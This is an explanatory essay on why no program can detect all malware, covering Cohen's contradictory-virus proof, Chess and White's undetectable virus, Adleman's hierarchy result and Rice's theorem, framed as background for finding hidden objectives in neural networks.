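# Why no program can detect all malware, and what that implies for finding hidden objectives in neural networks

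## What does it mean for virus detection to be undecidable?

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. In the early 1980s, Fred Cohen proved that virus detection is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus. His proof builds on work that Alan Turing published in 1936. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is also undecidable. A neural network is a program too, so people raise these results when they ask whether a network has a hidden objective, meaning a goal that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. Whether the results apply to that question depends on details that the word "undecidable" leaves out.

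### Cohen's viruses

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs "by modifying them to include ...". The copy therefore need not match the original. One of Cohen's examples inserts random statements between its necessary ones, so two copies may look quite different and still do the same thing.

Cohen's simplest example of a virus begins with the line 1234567, which serves as a marker. When a user runs it, it picks program files at random until it finds one without the marker, and attaches itself to the front of that file. Next it does damage if some condition, the trigger, holds. Then it runs the program the user wanted. In one version, the trigger is any date after 1984 and the damage is an endless loop. Until then, users would notice only a slight delay.

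Cohen's definition of a virus does not require harm. It covers a compression virus he described, which asks the user's permission, shrinks a program file to save disk space, and attaches itself so that the file can unpack when someone runs it. A compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable code) is also a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, but a program that travels through a network without infecting anything is not. Kopriva (2024), in *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*, complains that people now say "virus" for any malicious code, when the general word is malware. As Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, an essay for beginners, a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages may be malware to one owner and a welcome ad blocker to another. The narrow meaning of "virus" is more useful for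 a proof because whether a program copies itself into other files does not depend on the owner's preferences.

Cohen thought of the virus on 3 November 1983, as an experiment for a weekly security seminar, and his adviser, Len Adleman, named it. Adleman later told WeLiveSecurity (2017) that the two knew nothing of the self-copying programs others had already written. Cohen (1984), in *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, reports that the first virus took eight hours of expert work on a heavily loaded VAX 11/750, a minicomputer running Unix. Cohen put it inside a new program that drew pictures of the file structure, and advertised the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five attacks, the attacker gained all system rights in under an hour. The average time was under 30 minutes, and the shortest was under five. Even users who knew about the experiment were infected. The administrators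 then banned further security experiments on their machine.

In July 1984 Cohen tried again on a Univac 1108 that enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules, a scheme for keeping classified information away from users without clearance. The first infection came after 18 hours of connected time, and the virus later spread from a lower security level to a higher one. Cohen carried out the Unix infections by hand, and the Univac had no other users, so these small demonstrations are a poor guide to how fast a virus would spread unaided. They do show that a virus needs no flaw in the operating system, because it acts with the legitimate permissions of whoever runs the infected program.

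Fixing bugs therefore does not keep viruses out. Complete isolation does, since a virus cannot reach a computer that accepts nothing from outside, but Cohen judged isolation usually unacceptable. People who want to keep sharing programs thus have a reason to want a detector, a program that takes another program as input and outputs "malicious" or "not malicious".

### Programs as data

A detector can exist only because a program is also data. The same file of code is a string of characters to a text editor and a set of instructions to an interpreter. Cohen argued more generally that there is no fundamental distinction between information used as data and information used as program.

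Turing had made this precise before electronic computers existed. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of cells, each of which holds one symbol. A head reads one cell at a time. A fixed table of rules, written δ, governs every step:

δ(state, symbol read) = (new state, symbol to write, move left, move right or stay)

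The tape gives a Turing machine unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. Because the machine's table is finite, we can write it out as a string of symbols, put all such strings in order, and number the machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Turing then described a universal machine U, which takes the number i of any machine and an input w and does whatever that machine would do with w, so that U(i, w) = Mᵢ(w). Ordinary computers work on the same principle, so one computer can run many different programs.

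Other mathematicians in the 1930s defined computation in quite different ways, and all of their definitions turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004), mathematicians therefore accept the Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable in principle. So a proof that no Turing machine can do something applies to every program in every programming language.

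### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, such as "is n a prime number?" for every whole number n. Virus detection is a decision problem. As Evans states it, the input is a description of a program, and the output should be True if running that program can infect other files and False if not.

A decision problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer in finite time on every instance, and undecidable if no algorithm does. An undecidable problem may still be semi-decidable, which means that some algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever on a "no". For example, a program can look for a whole-number solution to an equation by trying all the candidates in order. If there is a solution, the program will find it. If there is none, the program runs forever, and someone waiting for it never learns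 that it won't stop. If a second algorithm confirms every "no" in finite time, the problem is decidable, because a program can alternate between steps of the two algorithms and one of them must finish.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. It is semi-decidable, since running the program confirms every "yes". Running it for a long time doesn't confirm a "no", because a program that has run for a million steps may stop at the next one. If the machine returns to exactly the same state, head position and tape as at an earlier moment, an observer can conclude that it will loop forever. But some machines run forever without repeating. Evans describes one with a single rule (write a 0, move right, carry on), which never repeats because the row of zeros keeps growing.

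Showing that all methods fail requires an argument about every possible method, not just the failure of two. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual argument, which has only a few steps.

1. Suppose that there is a program H that solves the halting problem. Given any program p and any input x, H always finishes, and it outputs "halts" if p halts on x and "runs forever" if it does not.
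2. Write a new program Q that contains H as a subroutine. Given a program p, Q uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own code.
3. If H outputs "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", Q stops at once.
4. Now run Q on its own code. If H outputs "halts" for this case, Q loops, and H was wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", Q stops, and H was wrong again.

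H was supposed to be right about every program and every input, but it is wrong about Q, so no such H exists. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it rules out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

This proof is not in Turing's 1936 paper, though textbooks usually credit it to that paper. Turing's machines were supposed to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and the closest result in the paper is that no procedure can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis used the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book. Since a machine could be made to print a special symbol when it stops, Hamkins and Nenu consider it fair to write that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied the same technique to viruses, using a program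 that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts.

### One program and all programs

Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions, here whether each possible program is a virus, and not of any single question in it. For any one program, the question is correctly decided by one of two trivial programs, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no". This is no use in practice, because someone still has to find out which of the two is right. Undecidability theorems therefore don't imply that any particular program is impossible to understand, though the existence of a correct answer doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it.

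The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one hard case of the halting problem, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts when it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether this program would ever halt. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it would not, but the general halting problem is still undecidable.

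A much larger example is the Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. No program can compute the answer for every n, but *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is 47,176,870 for five states. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and it was written in Coq, software that checks every step of a proof. The six-state case is still unsolved. On 30 October 2026 the BusyBeaverWiki, where the same community keeps its records, listed 608 machines, not counting equivalent ones, that a leading contributor had not yet settled. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts depends on a question about repeated arithmetic that resembles the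 Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem.

Deciding which six-state Turing machines halt on a blank tape is formally a decidable problem, because there are only finitely many of them and a table could list the right answer for each. That table exists as a mathematical object, but nobody can yet write it down. A problem can therefore be decidable without anyone being able to solve it in practice, and undecidability is also less of an obstacle than it sounds.

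Cohen concluded that for any particular virus, there is a detection scheme that catches it, but every scheme misses some virus. Refusing to run any file whose first line is 1234567 stops the simple virus above, but misses the same virus with 123456 as its marker. A defender who sees the virus first can choose a scheme that catches it. The theorem applies to a defender who must commit to one detector in advance and use it on every possible program.

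### False alarms, misses and what a verifier can promise

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless program as malicious, and it misses when it passes a malicious program as harmless. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy. As Evans notes, a detector that always answers "not malicious" never raises a false alarm, and one that always answers "malicious" never misses. But no detector can always finish and avoid both errors on every program. Any detector that always finishes must make infinitely many errors, because a programmer could correct a finite number with a table of exceptions and so obtain a perfect detector. Those errors can still be rare, and the theorem does not establish how often a detector must fail on the programs that people actually encounter. Cohen was willing to accept both kinds of error if the detector caught a large number of viruses.

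Computer scientists call a verifier sound if it never certifies a bad system, and complete if it certifies every good one. If the certificate means "this program is not a virus", a verifier that misses a virus is unsound, and one that refuses to certify a harmless program is incomplete. Designers who care about guarantees usually keep soundness and give up completeness by letting the tool abstain. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs built this way for the Busy Beaver work. Each one specialises in a particular pattern of non-halting behaviour and outputs HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN.

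No verifier for viruses can be both sound and complete, even with unlimited running time. Any infection happens after a finite number of steps, so simulating a program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually reveal an infection if the program is a virus. This makes being a virus semi-decidable. If a sound verifier also certified every harmless program in finite time, running it alongside the simulation would decide every case, which Cohen's result rules out. Every sound verifier therefore fails to certify at least one harmless program, however long it runs.

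An undecidable problem is different from an intractable one, which is decidable but takes too long to solve once the instances are large enough, either by every known method or provably by any method. For example, trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys on an encrypted file is certain to find the right one, but at a billion keys a second it could take about 10²² years. A faster machine would shorten that search, but no increase in speed or memory makes an undecidable problem decidable.

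## How does Cohen's proof work?

Cohen takes any proposed detector and builds it into a program that the detector misclassifies. He named this program the contradictory virus, or CV. It is the simple virus described above, except that it runs the detector on its own code before it infects anything.

### The contradictory virus

Suppose a perfect detector D exists. Given the code of any program, D always finishes and correctly outputs either "virus" or "not a virus". Cohen wrote a program that, in outline, has four lines.

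```
1. if D(CV) = "not a virus" then
2.     infect another program
3.     if the trigger condition holds, do damage
4. run the host program
```

Line 1 runs D on CV's own code. Lines 2 and 3, the body of the ordinary virus, run only if D outputs "not a virus". Line 4 runs the program that CV attached itself to, so that the user notices nothing.

If D outputs "virus", CV skips to line 4 and infects nothing. CV is therefore not a virus, and D has raised a false alarm. If D outputs "not a virus", CV goes on to line 2 and infects a file, so D has missed a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect detector exists. The argument does not depend on line 3, because Cohen's definition of a virus requires infection, not damage.

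The contradiction comes from supposing that D is perfect, not from CV itself. Once someone writes CV around an actual detector, CV is an ordinary program with a definite behaviour. Chess and White (2000) point out in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* that such a program either spreads every time it runs or never spreads, whatever its input.

### Three imperfect detectors

The simplest detector always outputs "virus". The CV built around it gets "virus" in line 1, skips the infection and runs the host program. The CV never infects anything, so the detector raised a false alarm.

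A second detector outputs "virus" if the first line of the program is the string 1234567. If CV begins with that line, the detector flags it and CV does nothing, so the detector has raised a false alarm. If CV begins with anything else, the detector passes it and CV infects a file, so the detector has missed a virus. Searching the whole file doesn't help, because CV contains the detector's code. If the string is written out in that code, the search finds it there and produces another false alarm.

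The third detector runs the program for 1,000 steps in a sealed-off copy of the computer. It outputs "virus" if an infection occurs in that time, and "not a virus" otherwise. CV starts by running this detector on CV, so the detector simulates a second CV, which also starts by running the detector. Simulating 1,000 steps takes at least 1,000 steps, plus a few more to report the result, so the simulated CV is still on line 1 when the 1,000 steps run out. The detector outputs "not a virus", and the real CV moves on to line 2 and infects a file. If the limit is raised to a million steps, the detector still misses the virus, because CV has to run the whole detector before it reaches line 2, and that always takes more steps than the detector simulates.

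Without a limit on the simulation, the detector would simulate CV, which would simulate CV, forever. Line 1 would never finish, so CV would infect nothing, and the detector would never output a wrong answer. The proof therefore has to require that D always finishes, because a procedure that may run forever, such as simulation without a limit, avoids the contradiction. Chess and White count failing to return an answer as a third kind of error, alongside misses and false alarms.

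### How a program can contain its own code

Line 1 gives D the code of CV, the program that contains line 1, and it is not obvious that such a program can exist. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns note a first difficulty in *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection* (1998). A language such as Pascal evaluates a function's arguments before running the function, so D(CV) would start by running CV, which would call D(CV) again, and the program would never get past line 1. D must therefore receive CV's code as text.

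The second difficulty is getting the program's own text into the program. Gladychev (2020), in *Computer Viruses: The Abstract Theory Revisited*, explains why copying it in by hand fails. The copy has to include the line that holds the copy, which has to include a further copy, and the program grows without end. The solution is to store everything except that one line. When the program runs, it uses the stored text twice, once as the body of the program and once to reconstruct the missing line. Together, the two pieces are the complete code. A program that prints this code is called a quine. A program that passes it to D does part of what CV does.

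The general statement is Kleene's second recursion theorem. Write φₑ(x) for the output of program e on input x. The theorem holds that for any computable function g with two inputs, there is a program e such that, for every x,

φₑ(x) = g(e, x)

For any computation on a program's code and an input, there is a program that performs that computation on its own code and the input. *On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective* (Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion, 2006) gives a short proof. It uses a function S, where S(p, y) is the code of program p with y filled in as its first input. Running S(p, y) on x is the same as running p on y and x.

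1. Let p be a program that takes y and x and computes g(S(y, y), x).
2. Let e be S(p, p), which is p with its own code filled in as the first input.
3. Running e on x is then the same as running p on p and x. By step 1 this gives g(S(p, p), x), which is g(e, x).

To get CV, let g(e, x) be the result of running D on e and then infecting the files in x if the output is "not a virus". D is a program, so g is computable, and the theorem supplies the program that Cohen needed. If g instead replaces every program in x with e, the theorem supplies an ordinary virus that overwrites every program with itself. Marion, in *ERCIM News*, describes Kleene's proof as a virus compiler, because it turns a description of what a virus should do into the virus. Gladychev remarks that real programs can get their own code more simply, by reading their own file from the disk. The theorem shows that Cohen's argument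 would hold even on a computer where programs couldn't do this.

### Evolved copies

Cohen made two further claims with the same technique. The first concerns viruses that change as they spread. Cohen showed that no program can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent, meaning that they always do the same thing. Such a test could let someone who has one copy of a changing virus recognise the others.

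Now let D be a program that is supposed to test whether two programs are equivalent, outputting "equivalent" or "different". Cohen described a virus that evolves into one of two forms, P1 and P2, which are identical except for one statement. If D outputs "equivalent" for P1 and P2, that statement prints a 1 in P1 and a 0 in P2; otherwise it prints nothing. D is therefore wrong either way, because the forms differ if it outputs "equivalent" and behave identically if it outputs "different". Each form needs the code of both, which is possible because logicians have proved several versions of the recursion theorem for two programs that refer to each other.

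P1 and P2 both infect other programs whatever D outputs, and D is wrong only about whether they print the same digit. Cohen himself noted that the two forms have the same viral effects and may differ only in side effects. The result therefore rules out perfect matching of variants, but a detector that flagged both forms as viruses would be right.

The same obstacle can also hinder an attacker. Cohen discussed a design by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, for a compiler that recognises the source code of the Unix login program and adds a backdoor to it. The compiler also recognises new versions of itself and adds both behaviours to them. Cohen's countermeasure was to write a new login program and compiler so unlike the old ones that the "best AI program of the day" could not establish the equivalence in the time a compilation takes. The infected compiler would then fail to recognise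 its targets. He added that evading the compiler would probably be quite simple for a defender who knew exactly how it recognised them.

### Does watching behaviour help?

Cohen also claimed that detecting a virus by its behaviour is no easier than detecting it by its code. A virus uses the same system services as other programs, so a monitor has to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses of them. His example was the compiler mentioned earlier, which is a virus by his definition when it compiles a new version of itself, something it does only on particular inputs. To know when the compiler acts as a virus, the monitor would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, and Cohen had already argued that precise detection by appearance is undecidable.

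That last step does not follow directly from Cohen's proof that no program can always determine whether another program is a virus. The monitor in his example has to determine whether some source code is a new version of the compiler, which is a different task. If "new version" means a program that does the same thing, the task is equivalence testing, and the conclusion follows from the result about P1 and P2 instead. If it means an exact copy, a simple comparison is enough. The example also relies on counting a normal and useful act as an infection, so someone who wants protection from unwanted programs could reasonably narrow the definition.

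A more basic problem with the claim is that "detection by behaviour" can mean either predicting whether a program will ever infect another or recognising an infection as it happens. The first is the original problem, and it remains undecidable even if the detector may run the program for a while first, as the 1,000-step detector did. The second is easier. CV defeats D by obtaining D's output before it acts, but a monitor can be built that waits until a program tries to write to another program's file, compares the data with the writing program's code, and blocks the write if they match. This monitor makes no prediction that CV could contradict, and it would stop every virus that copies itself exactly in this way. It would miss evolved copies that don't match and block programs that had a good reason to copy themselves. These errors come from the difficulty of deciding what counts as an evolved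 copy or legitimate copying, not from Cohen's contradiction.

### A known virus that no detector gets right

Cohen balanced these negative results by noting that every virus has a detector that catches it and every detector has a virus that escapes it. He inferred that variety helps both attackers and defenders. If all users ran the same defence, a single virus might defeat all of them, so it makes sense for users to run different, perhaps even incompatible, defences.

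Cohen's proof shows that any detector that always finishes and never raises a false alarm must miss a virus. If such a detector output "virus" for CV, the program built to contradict it, CV would be harmless and the output would be a false alarm. The detector must therefore output "not a virus", and CV then infects a file. A detector that always outputs "virus" misses no viruses, but it raises false alarms on harmless programs.

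The first half was that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected". That is true of a virus with a fixed number of forms, since a detector can store a copy of each and compare. Chess and White proved that it is false in general, if detection means detection without error. They treated a virus as a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. A detector for that virus must always finish, and must output "true" for the programs in the set and for no others. Their virus, W, begins with a program like this one:

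```
1. if the subroutine, run on this program, returns true, then stop
2. replace the subroutine in the new copy with a random program
3. spread, then stop
subroutine: return false
```

The subroutine in this first copy always returns false, so the program spreads. Each new copy has a random program as its subroutine. Many of the copies will stop at once or run forever, and those do not belong to W. But any program may turn up as the subroutine, including any proposed detector C for W. If C outputs "true" for s, the copy that contains it, then s stops without spreading, so s is not an instance of W and the output is a false positive. If C outputs "false", s spreads and its descendants eventually include the first copy again, so s is an instance of W and the output is a false negative.

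Cohen's theorem leaves a defender the option of waiting for a new virus, studying it and then writing a detector for it. With W, even someone who has a sample and understands it completely cannot write an error-free detector. Cohen proved that every detector gets some virus wrong, whereas Chess and White proved that there is a single virus that every detector gets wrong. W relies on random numbers, which many definitions of an algorithm don't allow, so an appendix to their paper describes a variant that instead counts through all possible programs in order and uses each in turn as the subroutine.

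Relaxing the standard a little doesn't change the result. Chess and White considered allowing a detector to report W in a program infected with some other virus. C still fails, because s is either an instance of W or not infected at all. Bonfante and colleagues instead let the detector flag any program that behaves like an infected one, even if the virus didn't produce it. They proved that for some viruses, no test that always finishes can flag every infected program without also flagging some programs that don't behave like one.

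In practice W is a weak threat, since nearly all of its random subroutines would be useless. Chess and White add that no user would object if a scanner flagged a program like s that happens not to spread, because it is so close to programs that do. Every scanner in wide use at the time already raised false alarms on an enormous number of possible files that would never exist on anyone's computer. Chess and White saw no reason why a program could not detect W well enough for all practical purposes, and thought theorists should try to define "well enough". In everyday work, they found Cohen's theorem useful mainly because it lets researchers dismiss, without studying it, any claim to detect all viruses "known and unknown".

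### Repairing the proof with a reduction

Cohen's proof has a small gap. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, a review of such theorems by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, credits Franz Steinparz with finding it in 1991. CV runs D, so if D is itself a virus, running CV infects files whatever D outputs. D can then correctly output "virus" for CV. Cohen's argument therefore rules out only perfect detectors that are not viruses.

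A different kind of proof can close the gap. Selçuk and colleagues divide the undecidability proofs in malware research into two types. Cohen's first proof is of the self-contradictory type. It assumes that a detector exists and builds a program that does the opposite of what the detector predicts. The other type is a reduction, which shows that a perfect detector would also solve a problem already known to be undecidable, usually the halting problem. Cohen published a proof by reduction in 1989.

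Evans gives a simple version of the proof. Given any program P, we can build a new program that first runs P and then infects a file. The new program reaches the infection, and so is a virus, exactly when P halts. Running a perfect virus detector on the new program would therefore reveal whether P halts, but no program can determine that for every P.

P might infect files itself and then run forever, which would make the new program a virus even though P doesn't halt. Evans avoids this by redirecting everything P writes to temporary copies of the files, and deleting those copies if P finishes. P then halts in exactly the same cases as before but can't infect anything. The same change would repair Cohen's original proof. If CV runs D with D's writes redirected, CV still gets D's output, and any virus inside D does nothing.

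Reductions also show that several narrower tasks are undecidable. Selçuk and colleagues list three: determining whether a program contains a given pattern of malicious behaviour, such as mailing itself to many addresses; determining whether a program unpacks and runs hidden code; and finding behaviour that appears only on a trigger, such as a date or a network command. The reasoning for triggers is much the same as in Evans's proof. The trigger could be the halting of an arbitrary computation, so a tool that found all triggered behaviour in all programs would solve the halting problem.

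### Is it only one contrived program?

A natural objection is that CV is an oddity. Nobody would come across such a program by accident, and a detector that was wrong only about CV would be excellent.

Each detector D has its own CV. If a programmer adds CV to D's list of known viruses or known harmless programs, the result is a new detector that gets its own new CV wrong. Each detector also makes infinitely many errors. Any program has infinitely many equivalents that differ only in useless statements, or padding. Bonfante and colleagues show how to build a numbered series of programs in which each one has different padding and can still refer to its own code. If each program in the series runs D on its own padded code and does the opposite of what D predicts, D is wrong about all of them. A computer can therefore generate an infinite list of programs that D gets wrong.

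These programs are all built to contradict D, but the ones in Evans's reduction aren't. Suppose that P simulates Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine that nobody has yet shown to halt or to run forever. The program that runs P and then infects a file contains no detector and doesn't refer to itself. It is a virus if and only if Antihydra halts. A detector that is always right would therefore have to determine whether Antihydra halts, and answer every other mathematical question that amounts to whether a program halts.

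In practice, though, the objection is sound. A sensible scanner would flag the Antihydra program because it contains code for infecting files, and if Antihydra never halts, the false alarm won't matter.

### How far above the halting problem?

Cohen's adviser, Adleman, developed a more abstract theory in *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (1988). He defined a virus as a computable function that turns every program into an infected form of itself. As Bonfante and colleagues restate the definition, an infected program does one of three things, depending on the other programs and data on the computer. It may injure, doing something unrelated to the original program. It may infect, doing the original program's work and also replacing some other programs with their infected forms. Or it may imitate the original program exactly.

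Adleman proved that recognising viruses in this sense is harder than the halting problem. Logicians rank undecidable problems by the "there is" and "for every" phrases needed to define them in terms of something a computer can check. A program halts if there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. This definition needs only one "there is", and problems of this form are the semi-decidable ones. A program halts on every input if, for every input, there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. Logicians write Π₂ for problems of this second form, with "for every" followed by "there is". Adleman's detection problem is Π₂-complete, which means it has this form and is as hard as any other problem that does.

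This puts detection one level above the halting problem. Even a computer that could solve every instance of the halting problem could not decide whether a given program computes one of Adleman's viruses. Detection is not semi-decidable either. It is harder than the halting problem because the function must produce an infected form of every program, and each infected form must behave as required in every possible environment. No finite number of test runs can confirm that.

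By contrast, being a virus is semi-decidable under Cohen's definition, because a single infection is enough to confirm it. Both results are correct, and they differ because they use different definitions of a virus. Bonfante and colleagues show this with their own definition, in which a program is a virus only relative to a function that describes how it propagates. Detection is Π₂-complete for some of these functions and decidable for others, although their first example of a decidable case is one where every program counts as a virus. In their theory, recognising the programs that a known virus has infected is always semi-decidable, but it is undecidable for some viruses.

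Researchers still disagree about which definition of a virus is best. Bonfante and colleagues object that Adleman's definition leaves out programs that multiply until the computer runs out of memory, because it assumes a fixed number of programs. Gladychev objects that their definition requires a virus and the program it infects to behave alike. A virus might infect every file when run on its own, but if the program it infects starts by deleting every file, the infected program has nothing left to infect. The choice of definition determines how undecidable virus detection is. It is harder than the halting problem under Adleman's definition but not under Cohen's.

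### Is the proof about viruses at all?

Thimbleby and colleagues objected more fundamentally that Turing machines are the wrong model for viruses. A virus infects other programs, but a Turing machine runs only one program, so it has no others to infect. A Turing machine also has unlimited time and memory, whereas a real virus succeeds because users lack the time and means to inspect everything on their computers. Their model therefore includes the names by which users call programs, and an observer who can examine only part of the computer's state. Roughly, an infected program is one that this observer can't tell from the original on most inputs, but that eventually behaves differently and passes the same property on to other programs.

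The question "is this program a virus?" makes no sense on its own, because the answer depends on what the program was supposed to be. Defining a Trojan horse as a program that secretly does something unwanted doesn't settle which of two programs is the fake. A hacker could say that the real login program is a fake version of the hacker's own.

Thimbleby and colleagues, using a different model, also conclude that detection is undecidable, because detecting Trojan horses or viruses as they define them is at least as hard as the undecidable problem of determining whether two programs compute the same function. Mäkinen's *Comment on 'A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection'* (2001) defended Turing machines as well understood and easy to elaborate, and proposed a model in which viruses are descriptions of machines on the tape of a universal machine. In *Reply to 'Comment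 on "A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection"'* (2001), Thimbleby and colleagues accepted that this approach was appropriate for basic undecidability results, but maintained that it reveals little about how infections spread or how to stop them. They also asked whether detection might be feasible if both the virus and the detector had limited resources, a question that Cohen's theorem doesn't address.

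They also criticize the proof itself. They argue that the names "infect-executable" and "do-damage" make CV look like a virus, but that the proof doesn't depend on what those routines do. The proof would still work if the infection were replaced with a harmless instruction such as x:=0, which sets a variable to zero. They conclude that Cohen proved a standard result about program equality and merely presented it as a result about viruses.

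The observation about x:=0 is right, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Cohen's paper gives a working outline of the infection routine in its example of a simple virus that attaches itself to the front of a file. With that routine in line 2, CV infects a file whenever D outputs "not a virus", so D is wrong about it. With x:=0 in line 2, the same argument proves that no program can always determine whether another program will ever set x to zero. The argument works for any action, including infection. Thimbleby and colleagues had found that the proof is more general than its title suggests, and Rice had proved a general theorem of this kind three decades before Cohen wrote his first virus.

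## How does Rice's theorem widen the result?

Henry Gordon Rice proved his theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University and published it in 1953. Cohen's proof concerns only whether a program infects other programs, while Rice's theorem applies to almost any question about what programs compute.

### The theorem and its proof

Some programs run forever on some inputs, so the function that a program computes may have no value there. Logicians call such functions partial. As before, φₑ is the function that program e computes, and φₑ(x) has no value if e runs forever on x. The theorem concerns any set C of partial computable functions:

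If a set C of partial computable functions is not empty and does not contain every such function, then no algorithm decides, for every program e, whether φₑ, the function e computes, is in C.

Each set C corresponds to a property of programs. For "squares its input", C contains one function. For "halts on input 0", C contains every function that has a value at 0. Other examples are halting on every input, returning 0 on some input, returning the same value on all inputs, and computing the same function as a given program Q. The two sets that the theorem excludes are easy to decide. For instance, no program solves the halting problem, so a detector for programs that solve it is correct if it always outputs "no".

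The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose that a program S always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program squares its input. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program T:

```
T(x):
1. run M on w and ignore the result
2. return x × x
```

If M halts on w, T reaches line 2 for every x, so T squares its input. If M runs forever on w, T never returns anything. Running S on T's code would therefore reveal whether M halts on w, which no program can determine in every case. We only have to write T's code and give it to S, without running T, which might never finish.

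The same steps work for any C that the theorem covers.

1. Let "loop" be a program that runs forever on every input. Suppose for now that the function it computes, which has no values at all, is not in C.
2. C is not empty, so some program b computes a function in C.
3. Given M and w, let T(x) run M on w and then run b on x.
4. If M halts on w, T computes the same function as b, which is in C. If not, T computes the same function as loop, which is not in C.
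5. An algorithm that decides C would therefore decide whether M halts on w.

If the function that loop computes is in C, we instead choose a b whose function is outside C. T then has the property exactly when M runs forever, so the algorithm would still solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem also has a proof in the style of Cohen's. *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (Caporaso and Corriero, 2007) presents it in C, so that beginners can follow it without learning about Turing machines. The proof assumes that a decider for the property exists, and takes one program s that has the property and another program t that lacks it. A short routine runs the decider on any program it receives, then outputs the text of t if the decider answers "yes" and the text of s if it answers "no". A stronger form of the recursion theorem, due to Hartley Rogers, supplies a program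 u that behaves like whatever program the routine outputs when it receives u. The decider is wrong about u in both cases, because u behaves like t and lacks the property if the answer is "yes", and behaves like s and has the property if the answer is "no". Cohen's contradictory virus is the special case of u in which the property is infection.

### A long calculation, then an infection

The program M in the reduction can be any calculation, including a search that mathematicians care about. Here is one that ends in an infection:

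```
1. for n = 4, 6, 8, 10, ...
2.     if no two primes add up to n, leave the loop
3. infect another program
```

Line 2 always finishes, because only finitely many primes are smaller than any given n. The program reaches line 3 only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that no such number exists above 2. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture, and computers have verified it for all even numbers below 4 × 10¹⁸, according to a post on the blog Explaining Science (2019, updated November 2026). *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) still treated it as a conjecture on 4 December.

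This program is a virus if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so, as with Antihydra, a perfect detector would have to solve an open mathematical problem. Watching the program run wouldn't help much, because it would have to repeat all the checking up to 4 × 10¹⁸ before it reached an untested number. If the smallest exception is far larger than that, the program is a virus by Cohen's definition, but no computer will ever run it for long enough to infect anything.

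Until recently, a search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the primes are distributed, would have been an equally good example. But on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that the proof has about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking proofs, and had passed the checks by the next day. In early December Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-studied open problems as resolved within six months, so Goldbach's conjecture may not stay open for long either.

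A proof of the conjecture would show that the program above is harmless, but Rice's theorem would still hold, just as the halting problem remained undecidable after Fermat's Last Theorem was proved. Rice's theorem would also apply to a better AI mathematician, because an AI system that runs on a computer is an algorithm. If it were used as a detector, it would give a wrong answer for some programs or never answer.

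### Which properties are semantic?

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, which depend on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. If two programs compute the same function, either both have a given semantic property or neither does. Having more than 1,000 lines is not a semantic property, because adding blank lines changes a program's length but not the function it computes. Properties of the text, such as its length or whether it contains an if statement, are called syntactic, and a detector can check them by reading the code.

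The theorem also doesn't cover questions about a limited number of steps. A detector can find out whether a program halts on input 5 within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. The property isn't semantic, because one program may take longer than another to compute the same function. The reduction fails for the same reason, since T runs M before it does anything else and may take more than 1,000 steps even if b does not. A detector can even decide whether a Turing machine halts within 1,000 steps on every input, because the head can visit only about 1,000 cells in that time and there are finitely many ways to fill them.

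A property that is not semantic can still be undecidable. One example is whether a program ever sets the variable x to zero, which is undecidable by Cohen's argument. Rice's theorem does not cover this property, because two programs can compute the same function even if only one of them ever sets x to zero.

Whether infection is a semantic property depends on what counts as a program's input and output. Cohen's virus runs the host program after infecting a file, so the infected program displays the same things as the clean one. If the input is what the user types and the output is what appears on the screen, the two programs compute the same function even though only one infects files. Infection is then not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

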